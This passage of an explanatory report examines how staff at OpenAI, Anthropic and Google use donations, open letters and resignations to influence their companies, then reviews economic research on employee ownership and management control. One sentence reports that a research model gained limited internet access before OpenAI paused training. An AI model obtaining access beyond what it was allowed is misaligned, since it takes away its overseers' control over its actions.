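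Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer at OpenAI, gave $200,000 to another committee that supported Bores. He told WIRED that he had spent four years on ways to reduce the harm AI might do to society, and feared the work would "have gone to waste" without rules to hold companies accountable. His gift was about two thirds of the lowest annual base pay in OpenAI's reported 2023 range. Equity probably helped make gifts of that size possible, but campaign filings do not show whether a donor has sold shares.

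The main sums whose source is public are these:

| Giver | Whose money | Recipient | Amount | Aim on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | Leading the Future | $25m by 30 June | Lighter regulation |
| Seven OpenAI employees | Personal | Guardrails Alliance | Over $215,000 | Stricter safety rules |
| Cerón Uribe of OpenAI | Personal | Committee supporting Bores | $200,000 | Stricter safety rules |
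| Dario Amodei | Personal | Super PAC for AI safeguards | $1m | Stricter safety rules |
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action | $40m in 2026 | Safeguards and export controls |

OpenAI says that it has given nothing to super PACs or candidates, and that employees who donate speak only for themselves. Brockman has said that the money for the super PAC Leading the Future came from him and his wife, according to Gizmodo. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* argues that the separation between the company and the super PAC is less clear. Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, endorsed the Illinois safety bill SB 315 after OpenAI did. The super PAC also came around to the RAISE Act after spending millions against its sponsor. The timing suggests a link to OpenAI, but both groups may simply have adapted to laws they could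 no longer stop.

Staff also challenged Brockman inside OpenAI. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports on the dispute using internal Slack messages. Challenging him cost the employees no money, and it may have achieved more than their donations, which were less than a fiftieth of what the Brockmans gave Leading the Future.

At Anthropic, staff and management mostly gave to the same side. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Employees gave to a super PAC linked to Public First, but the amount is uncertain. *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), a machine-written comparison of 13 outlets' coverage, found totals of $1.26 million and $2.2 million, from four or five people. The difference is close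 to the amount Amodei gave, so some outlets may have counted him as staff. Employees also gave more than $64,000 to state campaigns in Massachusetts while lawmakers there considered AI safety rules (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*).

Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown has recently given to Republicans, including $250,000 to the party's main Senate super PAC. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, notes that the donations coincided with the company's attempts to improve its relations with the Trump administration. An executive's personal gifts can help a company without appearing in its accounts, though the timing does not prove that Brown was acting for Anthropic.

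Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action, a bipartisan advocacy group, is at least 18 times what its employees reportedly gave. Management controls that money, and some of its purposes also suit the business. Anthropic says it supports tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against rivals who copy American models. Employees who share these aims add a little to the company's political influence. At OpenAI, by contrast, staff donors opposed the company's president, though with far less money.

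### How many people hold the wealth

Staff giving cannot be spread more widely than staff wealth, which is concentrated. Hill estimates that about half of Anthropic's employees hold roughly nine tenths of the staff's equity. The seven co-founders own well over a third of what founders and staff hold between them. Political giving is even more concentrated. Pho and Waldron found that two OpenAI employees gave $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, nearly all of what the seven donors gave.

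Power is still more dispersed when thousands of employees hold shares than when the founders hold them all. Two thousand donors can support causes that a single foundation would turn down, and some will disagree with management. Shorb expects midsize donors to matter a great deal for animal charities. But the donors work for the same company, and many joined because they shared its founders' view of AI, so their choices may be less varied than those of two thousand unrelated donors.

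This hardly counts as broad ownership of AI capital. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, or about one for every 30,000 American workers. If they divided their $232 billion among everyone in the United States, each person would receive less than $700. Dario Amodei himself has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Anthropic says its Public Benefit Fund could pay particular groups directly, including workers affected by AI. That could spread the gains far beyond its staff, but the company would choose the recipients, and the payments would not come with a vote.

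## When staff have opposed or backed their companies since 2023

In November 2023, 97 percent of OpenAI's employees signed a letter supporting Sam Altman. No staff action at a frontier AI company since then has drawn close to that share of employees. Most of the public letters since then have opposed something management was doing or planning. The largest had about a thousand signatures from two companies with nearly 200,000 employees combined.

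The table covers the main collective actions. The percentages are rough because the lists grew after they opened and the companies rarely publish exact headcounts.

| Date | Action | Signers and share of staff | Current or former | Equity at stake | For or against management | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | OpenAI letter threatening to quit | 747 (97%) | Current | Units worth far less if OpenAI collapsed, and a pending share sale | For the dismissed chief executive, against the board | Altman returned |
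| June 2024 | "Right to warn" letter | 13 (under 1% of OpenAI's staff) | 5 current, 8 former | Units that only OpenAI could let them sell | Against | No company publicly accepted all the demands |
| April 2025 | Court filing on OpenAI's restructuring | 12 | Former | Any units they had kept | Against | OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, under pressure from two states |
| Feb–March 2026 | "We Will Not Be Divided" letter | Nearly 1,000 (about 2% of OpenAI and 0.3% of Google at one count) | Current | OpenAI stock, or Alphabet shares | Against Pentagon terms that both companies later largely accepted | OpenAI promised to renegotiate parts of its deal |
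| Feb 2026 | Letter to Google's chief scientist | Over 100 | Current | Alphabet shares | Against | Google signed a deal |
| March 2026 | Court brief supporting Anthropic | Over 30 | Current | OpenAI stock, or Alphabet shares | For a rival | Courts split |
| April–May 2026 | Google letter on classified military work | About 1,000 (0.5%) | Current | Alphabet shares | Against | Google kept the deal |
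| Sept 2026 | Anthropic's vote on founder control | No public staff campaign has come to light | – | Shares and options | – | The founders gained control |
| By Nov 2026 | DeepMind petition on non-disparagement clauses | Not public | Current | Alphabet shares | Against | Google drops the clause from new contracts only |

### The "right to warn" letter

Thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI withdrew its threat to cancel former employees' vested units. They argued that staff are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while governments do not, but that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies themselves. They asked the companies to:

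- stop forbidding criticism about risks, and stop punishing it by "hindering any vested economic benefit";
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- let staff criticise their technology openly, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

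"Hindering" was a well-chosen word, because it also covers keeping a critic out of a tender offer, which OpenAI had not yet ruled out.

Eleven of the letter's signers were current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there all stayed anonymous, as did two who had left. The only current employee of any company to give his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who could sell any vested Alphabet shares on the stock market. This is consistent with the idea that a company's control over unsold shares keeps people quiet, but one person is weak evidence. Nanda also had less reason to fear his own managers, because the scandal behind the letter was at OpenAI.

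OpenAI responded to the letter by saying that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline. Later in June it gave former staff the same limit on selling shares as current staff, though probably more because of press reports about the old limits than because of the letter. Two Democratic members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, cited the letter in questions to Altman. They wrote that its signatories had declared "lost confidence" in OpenAI, a phrase that is not in the letter. California's 2025 safety law also requires something like the anonymous channel the signatories wanted, but only inside the company. The letter seems to have been more useful to lawmakers than to the people negotiating with OpenAI.

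### Former staff against the restructuring

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. OpenAI was then planning a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The twelve wrote that OpenAI's leaders had cited the nonprofit's control to recruit people and had told staff it was essential to the mission. At least four of them, including Daniel Kokotajlo, had signed the "right to warn" letter.

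Later that month, former employees joined academics and others in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in the states where OpenAI was headquartered and incorporated, respectively. According to Fortune, the signatories argued that ending nonprofit control would breach the duty owed to the charity's beneficiaries, the public. They also warned that the plan would remove the attorneys general's power to protect the public's interests as beneficiaries.

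In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. This is the clearest case since 2023 of a frontier company changing a major decision that current or former staff had publicly opposed. OpenAI credited its talks with the attorneys general and civic leaders. The attorneys general, unlike the former employees who opposed the plan, could have gone to court to stop it. The former employees' letters gave the officials testimony from insiders, but the officials were already examining the restructuring, so it is hard to say whether the letters made a difference. OpenAI also went ahead with much of what it wanted, including ordinary stock for staff and investors.

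The twelve former OpenAI employees had little to gain financially. Investors had made part of a large funding round conditional on OpenAI's restructuring, so any of the twelve who still held units were probably arguing against their own financial interest. But at least one had moved to Anthropic, and a competitor's employee may have other reasons to slow OpenAI down.

### The letters on the Pentagon's terms

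Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for every lawful purpose. It wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The government cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI.

Employees of both companies then signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", in which they accused the government of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*). The problem they had noticed is much like the one facing employees who consider quitting together. Each company might refuse if it expected the others to refuse, but would lose business by refusing alone. By signing the same letter, employees of the two rivals could reassure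 each company that its competitor was under the same pressure.

The Decoder first counted nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google. By 28 February there were 93 from OpenAI and 573 from Google, according to WrittenlyHub, a minor site whose figures fit the trend in better-known outlets. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* found that about half the signers had given their names. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that the total later approached a thousand. The 93 OpenAI signers made up about 2 percent of the company's staff, which then numbered about 4,500.

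The letter was fairly easy to support. It asked leaders to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands, and nobody threatened to quit. OpenAI had publicly endorsed the limits that Anthropic wanted, so OpenAI signers were asking management to keep to its stated position.

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, quotes her saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Altman later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

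That was a partial success, but the staff letter wasn't the only pressure on the company. Customers were also boycotting ChatGPT, which could hurt OpenAI's revenue immediately. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI thought OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, which Google's later contract did not (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

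More than 30 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's challenge to the supply-chain label. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the whole industry. Their employers sell to the same customers as Anthropic, so this was an unusual case of staff publicly helping a rival. The courts have since split, with one ruling for Anthropic in August and another upholding a parallel label in September.

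### Google, where staff can sell their shares

If AI staff kept quiet mainly because they depend on management to sell their shares, Google's employees, who can sell without a tender offer, should protest more freely than OpenAI's.

The evidence from the Pentagon letter is unclear. Most signers worked at Google, but only about 0.3 percent of Google's staff had signed when 2 percent of OpenAI's had. That comparison is unfair to Google because most of its employees do not build AI models. If every Google signer had come from DeepMind, which has several thousand employees, DeepMind's rate would have been well above OpenAI's. No published count separates DeepMind signers from those elsewhere in Google.

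Google's longer history shows more clearly that being able to sell shares does not give staff power over decisions. In 2018 about 4,000 employees, roughly 5 percent of the workforce, signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons.

Google removed that pledge from its website in February 2025. In spring 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a protest letter when news of the likely deal leaked, and about a thousand had eventually signed. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military and kept the deal. The Decoder noted that more than 100 of its AI employees had already asked Dean, the chief scientist, for the same limits as Anthropic's.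 Dean sympathised with Anthropic's position, but the employees could not stop the agreement.

Google staff could sell their shares in both years, so something else must explain the different results. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers' bargaining power and that Google had made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. She added that managers hope AI may replace some engineers. An anonymous DeepMind researcher made a similar point about automation and shrinking workforces.

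Refusing the contract had also become more expensive. In 2018 Google risked losing one programme, and Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. By 2026 several large competitors had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had not, and it faced exclusion from all military contracting. A protest by 5 percent of staff might also have failed under those conditions.

Some employees asked for less. The anonymous researcher wanted to use "the little leverage that exists" to get more transparency from management, and said many colleagues did not know about the deal. A low signature count at Google may therefore partly reflect ignorance of the deal, and does not show that everyone who didn't sign approved of it.

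### Do staff join more readily when management is on their side?

Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter, which its executives supported, but about one in fifty had signed the letter on the Pentagon at the last count that reported signers by company. Signers of the 2023 letter could see their managers' names on it, whereas the current OpenAI employees who supported the "right to warn" letter signed anonymously.

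But only one letter on management's side has drawn mass support, and it came during an emergency. In November 2023 every OpenAI employee risked losing their job and most of their equity, while the Pentagon contract threatened neither. A fair test would need a crisis of the same size in which executives were on the other side, and no frontier AI company has had one. Staff who agree with management also seldom need a letter, because they can support it by continuing to work.

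Anthropic's September 2026 vote on founder control was a less useful test of whether staff back their company than it might have been, because the plan reduced employees' ordinary voting weight but also gave them a limited vote of their own. That limited vote came with the employee stock that became Class E, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters story, described it as "tie-breaker votes" on some issues.

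No public staff campaign for or against the plan has come to light, but this silence can't be counted as support. Employees may have trusted the founders or liked the new class of stock. They may also have thought opposition was pointless, since the founders held far more voting shares. And few had a reason to start a public fight over who ran the company two months before a listing that would make many of them rich.

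Private objections are an even larger gap in the record. After failing to prevent Google's deal, DeepMind researcher Alex Turner announced on X that he had spent two months trying. If he had succeeded, outsiders might never have known about his objection. The dispute in which OpenAI employees made Greg Brockman back down became public because a journalist obtained internal messages. A list of public protests will therefore overstate how often staff fail, because employees who win an argument in private have no need to publicize it.

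The signers are also not typical of staff. Managers have less power to punish former employees, and people with strong views on AI risk are more likely to sign a letter about it. The same few people appear repeatedly in the OpenAI cases. None of the letters lists how much equity its signers held, so nobody can check whether people with larger holdings were less willing to sign.

There are few cases, but in them staff opposition has worked better when someone outside the company also had power over it. OpenAI retreated on exit agreements after press reports, kept nonprofit control after talks with two attorneys general, and promised to revise its military contract amid a customer boycott. The employees who signed the 2023 letter also had powerful allies in Microsoft and the investors, but employees who want their company to give up revenue have to look instead to regulators, customers or the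 press for support.

### Two resignations in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on the first and largest stage of training AI models, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He said their safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but did not say it was fake.

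Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and told Axios that its employees must stay for six before any stock vests. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Leaving before then made it harder to accuse him of self-interest. He also took some financial risk by criticising OpenAI, because he still owned equity in it and OpenAI decides when former staff can sell.

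He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat competitors. His warning was about what competition would lead the company to do later, which makes it less useful as evidence of misconduct but perhaps more persuasive as a forecast from someone who had worked at both companies.

Two current employees backed parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, according to Fortune (2026). Both used their own names, which nobody then working at OpenAI had done in the June 2024 letter. Anthropic's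 leaders have warned about extinction themselves, so agreeing with Coxon on that point was safer than opposing a company decision would have been.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). The AP report noted that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". An Anthropic spokesperson commented later, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*.

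David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI product launches, resigned and explained his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that those failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted OpenAI to take the kind of care that operators take at nuclear plants. He thought a new rule would not fix the problem because it lay in the company's culture. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

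Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years and described himself as one of its longest-serving employees. On a normal four-year schedule, most of his first grant would have vested. He may also have been able to sell shares in October 2025. He has not said what he owned or sold, so it is unclear whether money made it easier for him to speak.

Neither resignation is known to have changed a company's decision. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the Center for AI Safety credits them with a surge of public attention, which grew when company heads called for a slowdown. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, but this was after a research model had gained limited internet access and before Robinson's essay appeared.

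### Leaving or staying

Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed modern AI, published an open letter on 8 October asking safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warned about motivated reasoning, writing that he had played down the dangers of AI for years so that he could keep doing work he loved. Unvested shares give company staff another reason to make the same mistake.

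Bengio conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He is also recruiting for his nonprofit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he told readers that it needed "people like you".

Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified of the systems they are building, but fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. He left for METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, hoping to show that outside checks are possible. He thinks the public will not support slowing AI down as long as people can't see what happens inside the companies.

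Others have joined AI companies from outside. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was leaving a charitable funder to help design Claude's character. Someone in that job can affect how a widely used model behaves, which few outsiders can do. Being an insider also gave Hubinger's reply to Coxon its effect, because readers knew he had seen the company's safety work and still worked there.

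The main question in this disagreement is what would happen to the work if these people left. If a company could easily replace them with less careful researchers, leaving would make its models more dangerous. If it could not, leaving might slow it down, and staying would help it move faster. A company is more likely to have trouble replacing a few senior researchers than most of its staff.

Bengio's appeal also differs from the threat OpenAI's staff made in 2023 because he asks people to leave and makes no demand that a company could meet to keep them.

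## What employee ownership did to management power in other companies

Disputes between frontier AI companies and their staff go back only a few years, but economists have studied employee shareholders in other companies since the 1980s. American managers found in that decade that staff with shares could help them keep control of their companies.

### Why managers and workers may take the same side

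Pagano and Volpin (2005) argue in *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control* that managers and workers are natural allies against raiders when the managers own little of the company but greatly value running it. A raider is an investor who buys enough shares to take control against management's wishes.

The theory starts with how supervision affects pay. Suppose a company has 1,000 workers who could each earn $100,000 elsewhere, and each would give up $10,000 to avoid working hard. If the manager checks a quarter of the workers, a slacker has a 25 percent chance of losing the job and earning $100,000 elsewhere. The company then has to pay $140,000 to make hard work worthwhile, because a 25 percent chance of losing $40,000 equals the $10,000 burden of working hard. If the manager checks half of them, $120,000 is enough. Checking half the workers instead of a quarter therefore saves $20 million,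 but it makes the manager's life harder. Suppose the manager would give up $1 million to avoid that.

| | Manager with 2% of the shares | Raider with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Their part of the $20m saving | $400,000 | $10m |
| Value to them of a quiet life | $1m | $1m |
| What they choose | Light supervision, higher pay | Strict supervision, lower pay |

The manager gets a quiet life, the workers get an extra $20,000 each, and the other shareholders pay nearly all of the cost. Workers can rely on this arrangement because the manager would choose it even if no raider appeared. They also have good reason to fight a raider, who would cut their pay.

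Workers who own shares can make a hostile takeover unprofitable. For example, a raider might own 5 percent of a company and need the workers' 14 percent block to take control. Ordinary shareholders won't sell for less than their shares will be worth after the takeover, so the raider profits only on the original 5 percent, which gains $1 million. The workers would lose $20 million in pay and gain $2.8 million on their shares, so they would demand another $17.2 million to sell. The raider would therefore lose money even before legal fees. This works only if the workers bargain as a group, because otherwise each might sell and hope the others hold out.

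The alliance between managers and workers has limits. In this example, a manager who owned more than 5 percent of the company would gain over $1 million from strict supervision and would treat the workers just as the raider would. Pagano and Volpin also note that when a company's survival is in doubt, workers may prefer a raider who offers safer jobs at lower pay.

Two other studies support the theory's account of pay. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, 2003) found that when American states passed laws making takeovers harder, wages rose at the protected companies, while productivity and profits fell. *Do Entrenched Managers Pay Their Workers More?* (Henrik Cronqvist and colleagues, 2009) found that Swedish chief executives with more votes paid their workers more, but that the effect was weaker where they also owned a larger part of the company's value.

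### How Polaroid's staff helped defeat a takeover

In June 1988 Shamrock Holdings, an investment company owned by Roy Disney's family, told the camera maker Polaroid that it had bought almost 5 percent of Polaroid's shares and asked for a meeting. The two sides agreed to meet on 13 July. On 12 July Polaroid's board adopted an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), a trust that holds shares on behalf of staff, and gave it 14 percent of the company. Polaroid then cancelled the meeting while Shamrock's leaders were on their way.

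The size of the employees' block mattered because of a new Delaware law. A hostile buyer that crossed 15 percent had to wait three years to complete a merger unless it acquired 85 percent of the shares or got the approval of the board or two thirds of the other shareholders. If the employees refused to sell their 14 percent, Shamrock would fall short of 85 percent if holders of just over 1 percent more also refused.

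Shamrock sued, and its lawyers cited Polaroid documents about setting up the plan before a "raider surfaces", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Polaroid’s Rush on ESOP Illegal, Shamrock Claims*. Polaroid replied that it had been working on the plan before it knew about Shamrock. Both accounts could be true, since analysts had seen Polaroid as a takeover target for years. The judge, Carolyn Berger, upheld the plan in January 1989. She found it fair to shareholders, even though the board had adopted and enlarged it partly as a takeover defence.

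In her second ruling, *Shamrock Holdings, Inc. v. Polaroid Corp* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 1989), she wrote that the plan gave management "a leg up" because employees were likely to care more about their jobs than about a higher price for their shares. In January she had seen no evidence that a buyer could not win them over. By March more than two thirds of the employees had signed a petition against Shamrock, and their representatives had lobbied Congress.

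Shamrock offered $2 a share less for Polaroid if the ESOP survived. Its first offer was $42 a share if the courts cancelled the plan and $40 if they did not, and it later raised the two prices to $47 and $45. Polaroid's directors rejected every offer as too low. They argued that shareholders could not yet judge the value of a patent case against Kodak, in which Polaroid was asking for $5.7 billion. They also sold $300 million of preferred stock to an investment fund that advertised itself as a supporter of incumbent managers, and bought back shares at $50. The buyback increased the employees' percentage by reducing the number of shares outstanding. Berger calculated that, in the worst case for Shamrock, management would go into a shareholder vote with 33.4 percent of the votes on its side and Shamrock would have 9.6 percent.

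Shamrock gave up its bid for Polaroid in late March. Analysts and traders thought it could still make as much as $40 million before tax on its shares, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shamrock’s Losing Bid for Polaroid Ends Up Profitable*, and Polaroid agreed to cover about $20 million of Shamrock's costs. Polaroid's managers kept their jobs, and the employees paid for much of the defence. The ESOP had bought its shares with a loan, which Polaroid repaid with deductions from employees' pay. Ralph Whitworth, who ran a shareholders' group, complained that management had "set up a block with the employees' money".

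The fight fits the theory closely, though the petition suggests that staff also disliked Shamrock and felt loyal to Polaroid. The alliance did not protect staff for long. In 1990 a court ordered Kodak to pay Polaroid about $909 million, less than a sixth of what Polaroid had asked for. Polaroid went bankrupt in 2001, and the plan's trustee sold the remaining employee shares for nine cents each.

### What happened where employees held votes

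Other companies copied Polaroid, though tax breaks had already helped ESOPs spread. The number of American ESOPs rose from about 1,600 in 1974 to 11,500 by 2000. In 1999 the fashion company Gucci set up an employee stock ownership plan to help fight off a takeover bid by its rival LVMH. The bid failed, although an Amsterdam court later declared the plan void.

In their summary of research on plans like these, Pagano and Volpin cite Joshua Rauh's estimate that each extra percent of a company owned by its employees lowered the chance of a takeover by up to 2 percentage points. He also found that employee ownership fell by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points after Delaware courts approved the poison pill in the mid-1990s. A poison pill lets a board issue many cheap new shares if a raider buys too much of the company. If managers cut back on employee shares once they had another defence, they had probably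 issued them partly to prevent takeovers. Other studies found that share prices fell when companies announced defensive plans.

*Employee-Manager Alliances and Shareholder Returns from Acquisitions* examined companies whose employees had substantial voting rights. Managers at these companies were freer to make acquisitions that lost shareholders money, because they were better protected from hostile takeovers. But employees supported managers only where the company treated its employees well.

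*When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance* (2006), by Olubunmi Faleye, Vikas Mehrotra and Randall Morck, compared listed American companies in which employees controlled at least 5 percent of the votes with other listed companies. The companies with employee votes invested less in long-term assets, took fewer risks, grew more slowly, created fewer jobs and had less productive workers.

The paper's explanation is that most employees could lose much more in wages than they could gain on their shares. Suppose a project has a 60 percent chance of doubling the share price and a 40 percent chance of closing the company. An outside shareholder with $20,000 of stock would gain $4,000 on average. If the company closed, an employee with the same stock would also lose perhaps $30,000 in pay while looking for a new job, so the employee would lose $8,000 on average. Employees with votes will therefore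 back managers who avoid risks, even when outside shareholders would want to take them.

This comparison can't show whether the share plans or the companies' troubles came first, because companies in trouble often give staff shares in exchange for lower pay. *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership* (Kim and Ouimet, 2014) partly addresses this problem by separating small plans from large ones. Using census data on American companies, it found that plans with less than 5 percent of the shares made companies more productive and benefited both workers and shareholders. The benefits were weaker at companies with very large workforces, where one person's effort hardly affects the share price. Plans above 5 percent had much smaller benefits on average, because many companies had set them up to save cash on wages or prevent hostile takeovers.

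Employee ownership does not generally harm companies. *Sharing Ownership via Employee Stock Ownership*, a review of more than 50 studies, found better results on average but no automatic benefit. NCEO, an American organisation that specialises in employee ownership, cites an analysis of 102 studies covering 56,984 companies, which found a correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and performance, so ownership accounts for less than 0.2% of the differences in performance between companies. The damage in the other studies came mainly from large blocks of votes and from plans that managers had set up to protect themselves.

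### When the workers disagree with one another

Workers rarely control large companies. In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann attributed this more to the difficulty of making decisions together than to the common explanations, which are that workers lack money and can't afford to risk it all on one employer. He thought those explanations were incomplete because law firms and other partnerships often belong to the people who work in them.

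Nearly all outside investors want their shares to be worth more, but workers who control a company have to decide whose pay rises fastest, which office closes and whose job a machine replaces. If they do different jobs, these choices set one group against another. The arguments take time, and a majority may choose what suits it even when the company as a whole loses. Worker control therefore works best where the owners do similar work and share the profits by a simple rule, as partners in a law firm often do. Hansmann also observed that most American ESOPs avoid these problems by giving workers shares but very little control.

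United Airlines came much closer to giving workers control. In July 1994 its employees received 55 percent of the company in return for about $4.9 billion of cuts in pay and benefits over nearly six years. Pilots, machinists and non-union salaried staff took part, but flight attendants did not. The three groups received one board seat each, out of twelve, and the power to block some major transactions. The unions also had a say in choosing the new chief executive, Gerald Greenwald.

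At first the plan worked well, with United making money and its share price roughly quadrupling by late 1997. But most employees could not sell their shares until they left or retired, and their wages were still reduced. When the pay cuts ended in 2000, the pilots wanted to catch up. They refused overtime that summer while their union negotiated, and United cancelled thousands of flights. Management agreed to raise their pay by more than 20 percent at once. The machinists then demanded a large rise too.

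Unlike Polaroid's employees, United's did not protect their managers. The pilots opposed Greenwald's chosen successor, John Edwardson, who left in 1998. James Goodwin took over in 1999 and lost the job in October 2001, after he wrote to staff that the airline might "perish" and the unions called for him to go. United's workers were better placed to oppose management because they already had strong unions, which could bargain for them and gave them their own directors. Polaroid's plan gave staff a reason to resist Shamrock, but they had no comparable organisation to help them oppose Polaroid's management.

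United filed for bankruptcy on 9 December 2002, days after the government refused to guarantee $1.8 billion of loans. Employee ownership was probably not the main cause. Terrorists had hijacked two of United's aircraft on 11 September 2001, business travel had collapsed, and US Airways had gone bankrupt four months before United. Delta and Northwest, which employees did not control, went bankrupt in 2005. But United's employee groups struggled to agree on new cuts. In November 2002 the mechanics voted down a package that the pilots had accepted, as Hansmann's argument would predict. The bankruptcy left the employees' shares almost worthless.

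### Evidence that workers can restrain managers

Workers with some independence from management have also checked its power at other companies. *Corporate Governance Objectives of Labor Union Shareholders* (Agrawal, 2008) examines how pension funds linked to the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, voted on directors at 504 companies from 2003 to 2006. When several unions left the federation in 2005, it stopped representing workers at some of these companies, and its funds became more willing to support those companies' directors. The funds had apparently been voting against management partly to help the workers, which might benefit or harm other shareholders.

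Another study found a benefit for all shareholders. Insiders seemed to exploit private information in fewer trades at companies where workers had a stronger voice. *Corporate Governance and the Role of Labor* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) describes the research, which covered 5,054 American companies from 1996 to 2017 and used union membership to measure the strength of workers' voice. The researchers excluded trades that followed a regular pattern. Managers may behave better when an organised group inside the company is watching them, though unionised companies may also differ in other ways.

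Germany provides a cleaner test because workers there can have votes on the board without owning shares. NBER's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* explains that in some companies the workforce elects a third of the supervisory board and shareholders elect the other two thirds. The board appoints the executives, can dismiss them and takes part in major decisions.

A 1994 reform removed this requirement for stock corporations founded after August of that year, but older ones had to keep their worker directors. *Labor in the Boardroom*, by Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, compares otherwise similar companies founded before and after the cut-off. It found that companies with worker directors had more capital, such as machines and buildings, both in total and per worker. Critics had predicted that investors would put less money into these companies, for fear that workers would take the profits through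 higher wages. The companies did not pay higher wages than comparable employers, and they outsourced less of their work.

This does not fit well with the fear that workers with votes will drain a company, and the method is stronger than a simple comparison of companies that chose employee ownership. However, most of the companies were not listed, and the other board members can always outvote workers who hold a third of the seats. Larger German companies must give workers half the seats. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found in *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (2004) that investors valued such companies about 31 percent lower than those where workers had a third, although the two groups also differ in size and industry.

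Worker directors may have influence mainly because they pass on information. In 1991, Finland gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation in management. *Voice at Work* (2021), by Jäger, Jarkko Harju and Benjamin Schoefer, found that this had small effects on pay and job security and did not make workers less likely to quit. In interviews and surveys, people described representation more as a way to share information than as a source of power for workers.

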